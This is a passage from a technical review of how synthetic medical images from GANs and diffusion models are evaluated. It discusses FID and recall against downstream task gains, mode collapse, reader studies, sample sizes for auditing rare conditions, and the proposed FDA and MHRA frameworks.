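Wu and colleagues suggest that the later versions may have lost diversity, left out difficult cases, or produced some images that did not match their label, but they do not claim to know the cause. None of their seven metrics measures coverage separately, so the results cannot confirm a loss of diversity. An existing classifier recognised 93.2% of StyleGAN3's images as glaucoma, which makes widespread wrong labels less likely but gives little information about their variety.

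The experiment's design may also have affected the result, because about 97% of the glaucoma images in each combined set were synthetic. If an early version's images were obviously artificial, a classifier could learn to recognise them by their flaws and still learn what real glaucoma looks like from the real photographs. Convincing images with too little variety might do more damage, because the classifier would treat them as images of typical patients. Nobody has tested this explanation. The ten versions also came from a single training run, so they are weaker evidence than ten separately trained GANs would be.

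The diffusion models gave less dramatic results. τ was between −0.24 and −0.43 for seven versions of a model that generated glaucoma photographs, and between −0.05 and −0.33 for seven versions of another model that generated retinal cross-sections for a segmentation task. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with seven versions τ would have to be about −0.71 to reach significance, so a moderately helpful metric could still fail the test.

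### A curve instead of a straight line

In *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric*, Wallace, Heng and colleagues (2025) looked for a more complicated relationship. They trained several versions of PGGAN on 650 retinal cross-sections from 465 patients and used the generated images to help train a U-Net to outline fluid in the retina. They trained at least 30 U-Nets for each setting and averaged the results because scores varied considerably from run to run.

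Images with a very high FID hardly helped, however many the researchers added. Images with a moderate FID helped at first, but the benefit shrank as their number grew. The best description of the gain in Dice score was a curve that rises and then falls:

$$\text{gain} = A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ln \mathrm{FID} - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $A$ is the largest gain, which occurs at an FID of $e^{\mu}$, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. With the published values, that FID is between 93 and 109, depending on the number of images added, and the largest gain is between 0.040 and 0.057. On this curve, a set with an FID of 60 would help less than one with an FID of 100.

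Wallace and colleagues think memorisation is the most likely cause, since a PGGAN trained on so few images could lower its FID by copying them, but they did not check for copies. They also had few synthetic sets with low FIDs, so the falling part of the curve is uncertain. The evidence for this curve was about 5 times as strong as for the next best option when they added the fewest images, and about 70 times as strong when they added the most.

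Their results with ordinary augmentation show why a very low FID can be worthless. Blurring the real scans almost imperceptibly gave an FID of 0.371, but such scans contain almost nothing new. Synthetic images generally helped more than ordinary augmentation, even though their FIDs were mostly higher.

### Realistic images that did not help

In *The Beauty or the Beast*, Xing, Nan and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example of collapse making realistic images useless. They compared StyleGAN2 with a latent diffusion model and VQ-VAE2, a type of autoencoder that can generate new images. They used two datasets, small pictures of six kinds of tissue and chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. The table shows how accuracy changed when they added each generator's images to the real training set. The X-ray results come from a version of the experiment with any text cropped out of the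 images.

| Generator | Tissue FID | Tissue recall | Change in accuracy (points) | X-ray FID | X-ray recall | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE2 | 201.85 | 0.16 | −5.73 | 81.59 | 0.00 | +1.60 |
| StyleGAN2 | 82.38 | 0.21 | +0.08 | 14.08 | 0.31 | +1.44 |
| Latent diffusion | 62.56 | 0.43 | +3.64 | 39.08 | 0.01 | +8.01 |

StyleGAN2's tissue images fooled expert readers but barely improved accuracy. As in the breast image contest, Xing and colleagues averaged the generated images of each tissue type. Clear edges remained, whereas the real images averaged to a blur. FID and recall ranked the three generators correctly here, but ordinary augmentation helped even more, raising accuracy by 4.07 points despite a poor FID of 185.89.

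The ranking was reversed for the X-rays. Most of the original X-rays of healthy children had a letter R in roughly the same place, so classifiers could use the letter instead of the lungs. StyleGAN2 reproduced the letter well, while the diffusion model drew it badly.

Xing and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic X-rays alone, then adjusted only the last layer using real ones. When the images included text, the classifier trained on StyleGAN2's images was 1.76 points more accurate than one trained on real images, but with the text cropped out it was 13.30 points less accurate. For the diffusion model's images, the difference from real images was less than one point in both cases.

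FID and recall were therefore both better for the less useful X-rays. The diffusion model's recall of 0.01 may reflect unrealistic texture more than missing anatomy. This result comes from a single dataset with an unusual flaw, but hospital images often contain such markings, and copying them faithfully improves a GAN's FID.

### One set of images, three classifiers

Noriega Cedeño added the same synthetic brain MRI images to the training sets of three kinds of classifier. The images came from twelve StyleGAN2 generators with fairly good FIDs, between 25 and 54, but recall below 9%. The test set had 1,000 real images, and each result is an average over ten training runs.

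A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, did not improve. It used fixed Inception features, so it could not learn new ones from the extra images. A small convolutional network improved from 93.9% to between 94.7% and 95.0%, but the gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. MobileViTV2, a larger network that had already learned from photographs, gained 1.02 percentage points in the best case, which was significant. (The published averages differ by only 0.80 points because the main analysis calculated the gain differently.)

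The FID of the images was the same each time, so it could not have predicted all three outcomes. Recall also did not predict which classes would benefit most. Glioma had the highest average recall, 6.5%, but scans without a tumour gained the most, with recall of 4.0%. With only four classes, all with low recall, this comparison cannot show whether a generator with much better coverage would have helped more. Noriega Cedeño also did not compare the synthetic images with ordinary augmentation.

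*Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit on a task with far more severe class imbalance. Only about 2% of its roughly 20,000 real training images of skin lesions showed melanoma. Adding 6,500 melanoma images generated by StyleGAN2 raised a classifier's AUC for recognising melanoma from 0.925 to 0.945.

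That result is uncertain because the test set contained only 40 melanomas. The standard error of each AUC is roughly 0.03, which is larger than the gain. If the published accuracy and F1 scores use the same cut-off for calling a lesion melanoma, they imply that the classifier trained on real images found about 30 of the 40 melanomas, with about 290 false alarms. The one trained with synthetic images found only about six melanomas, with almost no false alarms. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so the gain may still be real, but a clinic would need to choose a very different cut-off before using the second classifier.

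Lin, Shen and colleagues also ran an existing classifier on the synthetic melanomas. It recognised 83.3% of them, compared with 98.8% of real ones. They consider synthetic images useful for training only if a good classifier recognises them, which seems too strict. Some of the unrecognised images may be malformed, but others could be unusual melanomas that a classifier needs to learn.

Their comparison of four GANs shows another weakness of FID. StyleGAN3-R, a version designed to handle rotated images consistently, had the lowest FID, 26.47, but about 60% of the StyleGAN3-R images they inspected had a grid-like pattern. They rejected it and ran the classifier tests only on StyleGAN2, so the study doesn't show whether FID predicts how useful a GAN's images are for training.

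They also tried to detect collapse with the Fréchet Medoid Distance, which measures how far generated images are from the most central real image. StyleGAN3-T, another version, had the best Fréchet Medoid Distance but the worst FID, 246.42. They interpreted this combination as partial mode collapse. This is possible because a GAN that repeated one typical melanoma would have a very good Fréchet Medoid Distance. But they also found that the StyleGAN3-T images lacked fine detail, which could explain much of the poor FID.

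### The case for FID

FID does at least separate very bad generators from good ones. Skandarani and colleagues concluded this in 2021, and the study by Wallace and colleagues supports it, since the high-FID images there were useless. A developer with fifty training runs could sensibly use FID to discard the obvious failures before spending time on downstream tests.

FID can sometimes rank better generators correctly too. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) compared two diffusion models, only one of which had first been trained on photographs. Each model generated 100,000 images with the same mix of 19 conditions, and researchers trained a classifier on each set. The classifier trained on images from the model with the better FID (40.8 versus 72.7) had an average F1 score of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for the other. However, with only two models, FID had an even chance of ranking them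 correctly by luck. Both classifiers also scored far below the 0.72 achieved with real images, so a large improvement in FID closed only a small part of the gap.

Scores may predict task performance better when they are calculated with better features. *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between a segmentation program's Dice score and a modified Inception Score that uses features suited to tissue images, which would account for about a third of the variation in Dice. In image-to-image translation, Konz and colleagues' hand-crafted features also tracked task performance better than FID did.

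### Whether the metric is at fault

A metric can measure images well and still correlate weakly with task performance. If a hospital already has 100,000 real scans and adding more barely improves its diagnostic program, even a perfect generator could add very little, and a mediocre one might also change nothing. The gain from every generator would be about zero, so there would be hardly any differences for a metric to predict.

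The choice of generator matters more when there is less real data. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), which is not about medical images, derives a similar result mathematically. The best ratio of synthetic to real data increases as the real dataset shrinks, and synthetic data become less necessary when real data are plentiful.

The clearest medical test of this used diffusion models. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* inserted synthetic kidney tumours into 160 healthy CT scans and added them to 4, 8 or 16 real scans with tumours. It generated the tumours either one slice at a time, with or without the two preceding slices as context, or as whole volumes. The table shows the average Dice score for real tumours over ten random selections of real scans.

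| Training data | FID of tumours | 4 real scans | 8 real scans | 16 real scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans only | – | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| With separate slices | 66.7 | 0.774 | 0.877 | 0.901 |
| With slices in context | 66.0 | 0.855 | 0.924 | 0.939 |
| With whole volumes | 80.8 | 0.819 | 0.912 | 0.939 |

Some of the mismatch clearly comes from FID, or at least from how people calculate it. Tumours generated as separate slices had nearly the same FID as those generated in context, but they made segmentation much worse when there were only four real scans. Their brightness jumped 3.7 times as much on average from one slice to the next, which an FID calculated from individual slices cannot detect.

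But whether the same synthetic tumours helped also depended on the amount of real data. Tumours generated in context did not significantly change the Dice score with four real scans, but improved it with 8 or 16. This does not fit the rule that synthetic data help most when real data are scarcest. With four scans, Dice scores depended more on which patients were chosen than on the method, and ranged from 0.733 to 0.923 with the same method.

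The choice of outcome also mattered. At all three sizes, tumours generated in context or as whole volumes cut the false alarm rate from 16–20% to 2–7%. The synthetic tumours would have seemed useless if judged only by Dice scores with four real scans.

Using several metrics may work better than using one. Seyfarth and colleagues tested 233 combinations of fault and severity in real lung CT scans and chest X-rays, and no single metric detected every fault. Adding a second metric to FID improved predictions of how severe some faults were, although they chose which examples to highlight after seeing the results. They did not train medical models on the altered images, so it is unknown whether the same combinations of metrics would predict how useful images are for training.

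A score that perfectly predicted whether synthetic images help training could still fail to detect mode collapse. Noriega Cedeño's generators had very low recall, yet their images still helped one classifier. An improvement on a downstream task is therefore not evidence that a GAN covers the variety among patients.

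## What expert readers and checks on rare conditions add

A radiologist can notice a missing artery that a feature extractor does not detect, so expert readers may catch problems that the metrics and downstream tasks miss. In most reader studies, however, experts judge only whether each image looks real, and a GAN's images can still look real after it has lost most of its variety.

### Why a collapsed GAN can pass

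Readers in a visual Turing test usually judge images one at a time. With equal numbers of real and generated images, their expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{"real"} \mid \text{real image}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[P(\text{"generated"} \mid x)\big]$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of generated images. The second term averages over single images, so differences between the images don't enter into it. A GAN that could make only one perfect image would pass if each reader saw that image once.

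Mode collapse can improve a GAN's results in a reader test. Suppose readers cannot tell generated angiograms with one or both communicating arteries from real ones, and reject half of them by guessing. They reject 90% of generated angiograms with neither artery, because the GAN draws these badly. If these make up 20% of the output, readers reject 58% of the generated images. If the GAN stops producing them, readers reject 50%, so the GAN appears to have improved.

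Skandarani and colleagues gave a visual Turing test to four experts, each with more than 15 years' experience in cardiology. Each judged 100 heart MRI images, half real and half from StyleGAN, and their average accuracy was 60%. The real dataset had equal numbers of healthy people and patients with each of four kinds of heart disease. A GAN that made only healthy hearts would have missed four of these five groups, yet the experts might have been no better at telling its images from real ones. Skandarani and colleagues concluded that no GAN reproduced the full richness of the data, but they based this on the segmentation results.

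### Larger reader studies

*Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* (2021) collected 3,000 judgements from ten readers on whether CT images were real or generated by a PGGAN. Overall accuracy was 59.4%, and it varied only from 58.0% to 60.5% across three groups with different levels of experience. Readers correctly identified 51.9% of the generated images, which the study reports as no better than guessing.

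That comparison is misleading, because the readers leaned towards answering "real". They gave this answer for 67% of the real images and 48% of the generated ones. Readers who couldn't tell the difference would have given it equally often for both.

Averages can also hide large differences between readers. In *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs* (2023), six radiologists tried to tell PGGAN images from real X-rays in two tests, with average accuracies of 67.4% and 69.9%. Individual accuracy in the first test ranged from 46% to 91%. Agreement between readers was low, with kappa values of 0.10 and 0.14 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With only two or three of these readers, the same images could have seemed either indistinguishable from real X-rays or easy to spot, depending on who was chosen.

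Readers in newer studies answer the same question under a stricter procedure. The four radiologists in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026) still judged the X-rays one at a time, but they did not know how many were synthetic, so they couldn't adjust their answers to an expected share.

Khosravi and colleagues call human evaluation a gold standard, though a subjective one that needs readers with a wide range of experience. Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting*, call it inconsistent and hard to scale, and warn that it may miss small statistical deviations. The second view is more accurate for mode collapse, because a set of images that lacks a variant may contain no faulty image for a reader to find.

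### Reader tests that could reveal collapse

Readers could compare sets of images, much as a packed discriminator does. A researcher might show them two panels of 20 angiograms, one real and one generated, and ask which is less varied. If 20% of real scans show neither communicating artery, 99% of real panels would contain at least one such scan, and a GAN that had lost the variant would never generate one. If a variant occurs in only 5% of patients, 64% of real panels would contain an example, so the readers would need many panels. Some comparisons should use two real panels, to show how often chance differences mislead readers.

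Readers can also record what each image shows. *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography* (2023) tested whether GAN-generated X-rays were clinically informative by having five radiologists sort real and generated images into four groups: effusion (fluid around the lungs), enlarged heart, lung mass and no findings. With random samples of real and generated X-rays, the same task would also show whether each finding appears in the generated images as often as it appears in real ones.

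The findings that readers record can also hint at lost variety within a disease. In *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants* (2024), three radiologists separated normal images from those with the lesion, a small fracture near the end of the shin bone. Their AUC was 94% on synthetic images and 90% on real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But their agreement was clearly higher on the synthetic images, with a kappa of 0.96 compared with 0.84. Perhaps the model made many obvious fractures and few subtle ones, which would be intra-class collapse, or the synthetic images may simply have been clearer.

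Readers could also look for duplicates, as in the birthday test. Each heart expert saw 50 generated images. If a GAN could produce only 1,000 distinct images, all equally likely, a sample of that size would have a 71% chance of containing at least one repeat. A reader checking one image at a time for artefacts could easily miss it. A researcher could instead mix the most similar generated pairs with the most similar pairs from an equally large set of real patients, then ask readers whether each pair shows the same patient, without telling them which pairs are real. If readers say yes to many more of the generated pairs, the GAN is probably repeating itself.

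### Counting by clinical category

The most direct test of clinical coverage is to compare the shares of clinical categories in real and generated images, as Deshpande and colleagues did with breast types. A fuller audit would label a random sample of generated images by disease, anatomy, severity, scanner type and patient group.

Severity is best treated as a measurement. Radiologists describe an enlarged heart by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A GAN could generate the right number of enlarged hearts but make them all only mildly enlarged. Comparing the full range of ratios in real and generated images would reveal this.

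Patient groups are harder to check because a generated image does not come from a real patient. Its "age" or "sex" is either a label the user requested, which the image may not match, or an estimate made from the image.

### How many images an audit needs

If a condition appears in a share $p$ of images, the chance of seeing at least one case among $n$ independent images is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For this chance to reach 95%,

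$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a condition appears in 1% of images, a sample needs 299 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. The heart MRI test had 50 generated images, so even with a perfect GAN, there would have been a 61% chance that none showed such a condition.

One case among 300 images doesn't show that the rate is right, though. A GAN that made the condition only 0.2% of the time, a fifth of the correct rate, would still have a 45% chance of producing at least one. Estimating the share to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, takes about

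$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

images. The table shows what this means for a 1% condition.

| Purpose | Images needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one case | 299 |
| Estimating the share to within 0.5 percentage points | About 1,500 |
| Estimating the share to within 0.2 percentage points | About 9,500 |
| An 80% chance of detecting that the GAN makes it half as often as it occurs in patients | About 4,700 generated and 4,700 real |

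Checking combinations of traits takes even more images. If 5% of patients have a disease, a fifth of those cases are severe and a quarter of all scans come from one type of scanner, then severe cases from that scanner make up 0.25% of scans, assuming that severity and scanner are unrelated. A reader would need about 1,200 images for a 95% chance of seeing one. An audit of 40 categories will produce about two "significant" differences by chance at the usual 5% level, so a researcher should repeat any surprising result with new images.

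The number of real patients also limits an audit. If 5 of a hospital's 500 patients have the condition, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. A GAN that shows the condition in 0.5% of its images might therefore be generating it half as often as it should, or often enough.

### When the labeller fails on rare cases

Few experts have time to label 9,500 images, so a large audit usually needs an automatic labeller, which may do badly on rare conditions. For example, a labeller might find 70% of the cases of a condition that 1% of patients have, and wrongly report it in 1% of images without it. If a GAN never generates images showing the condition, the labeller will still report it in 1% of the generated images, which matches the true rate among patients.

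Running the same labeller on real scans helps. It would report the condition in 1.7% of them, compared with 1.0% of the generated images, but detecting that difference reliably would take about 4,400 images of each kind. If $s$ is the share of true cases that the labeller finds, $f$ is its false alarm rate and $r$ is the share of images in which it reports the condition, the true share is

$$q = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

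The correction assumes that the labeller has the same error rates on generated images as on real ones, but a GAN's artefacts could easily change those rates. A sensible compromise is for experts to check every image the labeller marks as showing the rare condition, plus a random sample of the others.

### Coverage of findings in chest X-rays

Disease labels can be too broad to show which findings a dataset lacks. In *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) separate diagnoses, such as suspected cancer, from the "concepts" that support them, such as a lung mass or enlarged lymph nodes. A dataset can contain many cases of suspected cancer but hardly any with a particular combination of findings.

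Rafferty and colleagues' method, CARPA, starts from a real X-ray and its list of findings. It swaps, adds or deletes findings on the list, and a diffusion model then edits the X-ray to match. They compared the shares of six diagnoses and many finer findings in 10,000 edited images with those in about 40,000 real ones. This comparison shows how to audit findings, but it provides little evidence about collapse in GANs because every edited image keeps a real patient's anatomy.

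For the edited images, however, these shares describe what the researchers had requested. To check what the images showed, the researchers had a vision-language model describe each one. On average, the descriptions left out 29% of the requested findings, and 49% of the findings they mentioned had not been requested. Two radiologists also examined 100 of the images. They judged 94% and 88% of them to be real, but fully agreed with the intended findings in only 61% and 59%.

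The radiologists' answers show that an image can look real without clearly showing the finding it is labeled with, so counts of requested findings probably overstate coverage. The vision-language model's errors are harder to interpret because they could come from either the editing or the description. Running the model on real X-rays with confirmed findings would help separate the two.

### Under-represented patients

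Khosravi and colleagues report that generating extra images of minority groups or of patients with rare diseases has narrowed the "fairness gap", the difference in how well a medical model works for different groups, by 40%. This result is a good reason to try the method, but like other downstream results, it doesn't show that the generated images cover the variety within each group.

*High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* (2023) used CycleGAN to turn mammograms of fatty breasts into mammograms of dense ones, aiming to make mass detection fairer. Three specialists rated real and generated mammograms on a six-step scale from "real" to "fake". The scale gives more detail than a yes-or-no answer but still measures only realism. All the generated mammograms in the test began as images of the fattiest type of breast from a single collection, so they may have kept the shapes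 and sizes of fatty breasts. An audit could check this by comparing their shapes and sizes with those of naturally dense breasts.

### What regulators' scientists propose

Scientists at the FDA have proposed a standard report card for synthetic medical data, and diversity is part of it. Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation*, set out seven criteria:

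- Congruence is how closely the synthetic data match the distribution of patient data.
- Coverage is how much of the "variability, range, and novelty" in patient data they capture.
- Constraint is whether they respect known limits, such as the number of nipples in a mammogram.
- Completeness is whether they include the necessary details, such as annotations.
- Compliance concerns privacy, file formats and other requirements.
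- Comprehension is how clearly the documentation explains the way the data were made.
- Consistency is whether quality holds up across patient groups and over time.

Consistency across groups matters as well as coverage in checks for mode collapse, because a good overall score can hide poor coverage of a small group. The scorecard also has sections for downstream tests, reader studies and the population from which the reference set was drawn.

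The suggested coverage metrics include recall, coverage and the Vendi Score, but also the Inception Score, which can rate a GAN that produces only one image per class above real scans. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest combining the metrics for each criterion into one score with a threshold, while still publishing the separate results. A combined score could easily hide the result of the one metric that detected a missing group.

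Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) turned the scorecard into free software in *Beyond Fidelity*. It measures coverage by plotting real and synthetic images on a two-dimensional map of their features and drawing a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents, around each set. The score is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one.

Mammograms from a StyleGAN2 scored 0.41 against a set of American mammograms, and those from a diffusion model scored 0.76. The GAN was trained on Vietnamese mammograms and the diffusion model on Swedish ones, so the gap may reflect differences in patients or equipment more than the type of generator.

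The outline is also a weak test of collapse because gaps in the middle don't affect it. In the number-line example, a GAN that made only the extremes, 0 and 12, would get a perfect score. The score also depends on which features are measured. Kahaki and colleagues tested simulated head CT scans that deliberately included variations in the circle of Willis. These scans got low coverage scores because they varied much less than real scans in brightness and texture. A GAN with realistic brightness but no variations in the circle of Willis might score higher.

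Kahaki and colleagues do not set a passing score, and they are still studying how the scores relate to performance on downstream tasks. Their paper does not necessarily represent the FDA's official position.

The UK medicines regulator (MHRA) and the PHG Foundation, a health policy group, convened experts to consider synthetic data in medical AI. Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, name fidelity, representativeness and transparency as the main principles. Representativeness means reflecting "the full diversity of the target intended use population", which is a stricter standard than matching the training set. A GAN that perfectly copied one hospital's scans could fail that standard if the device was meant for the whole country. The document is not official guidance and excludes synthetic images, although some of its principles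 may inform later guidance on them.
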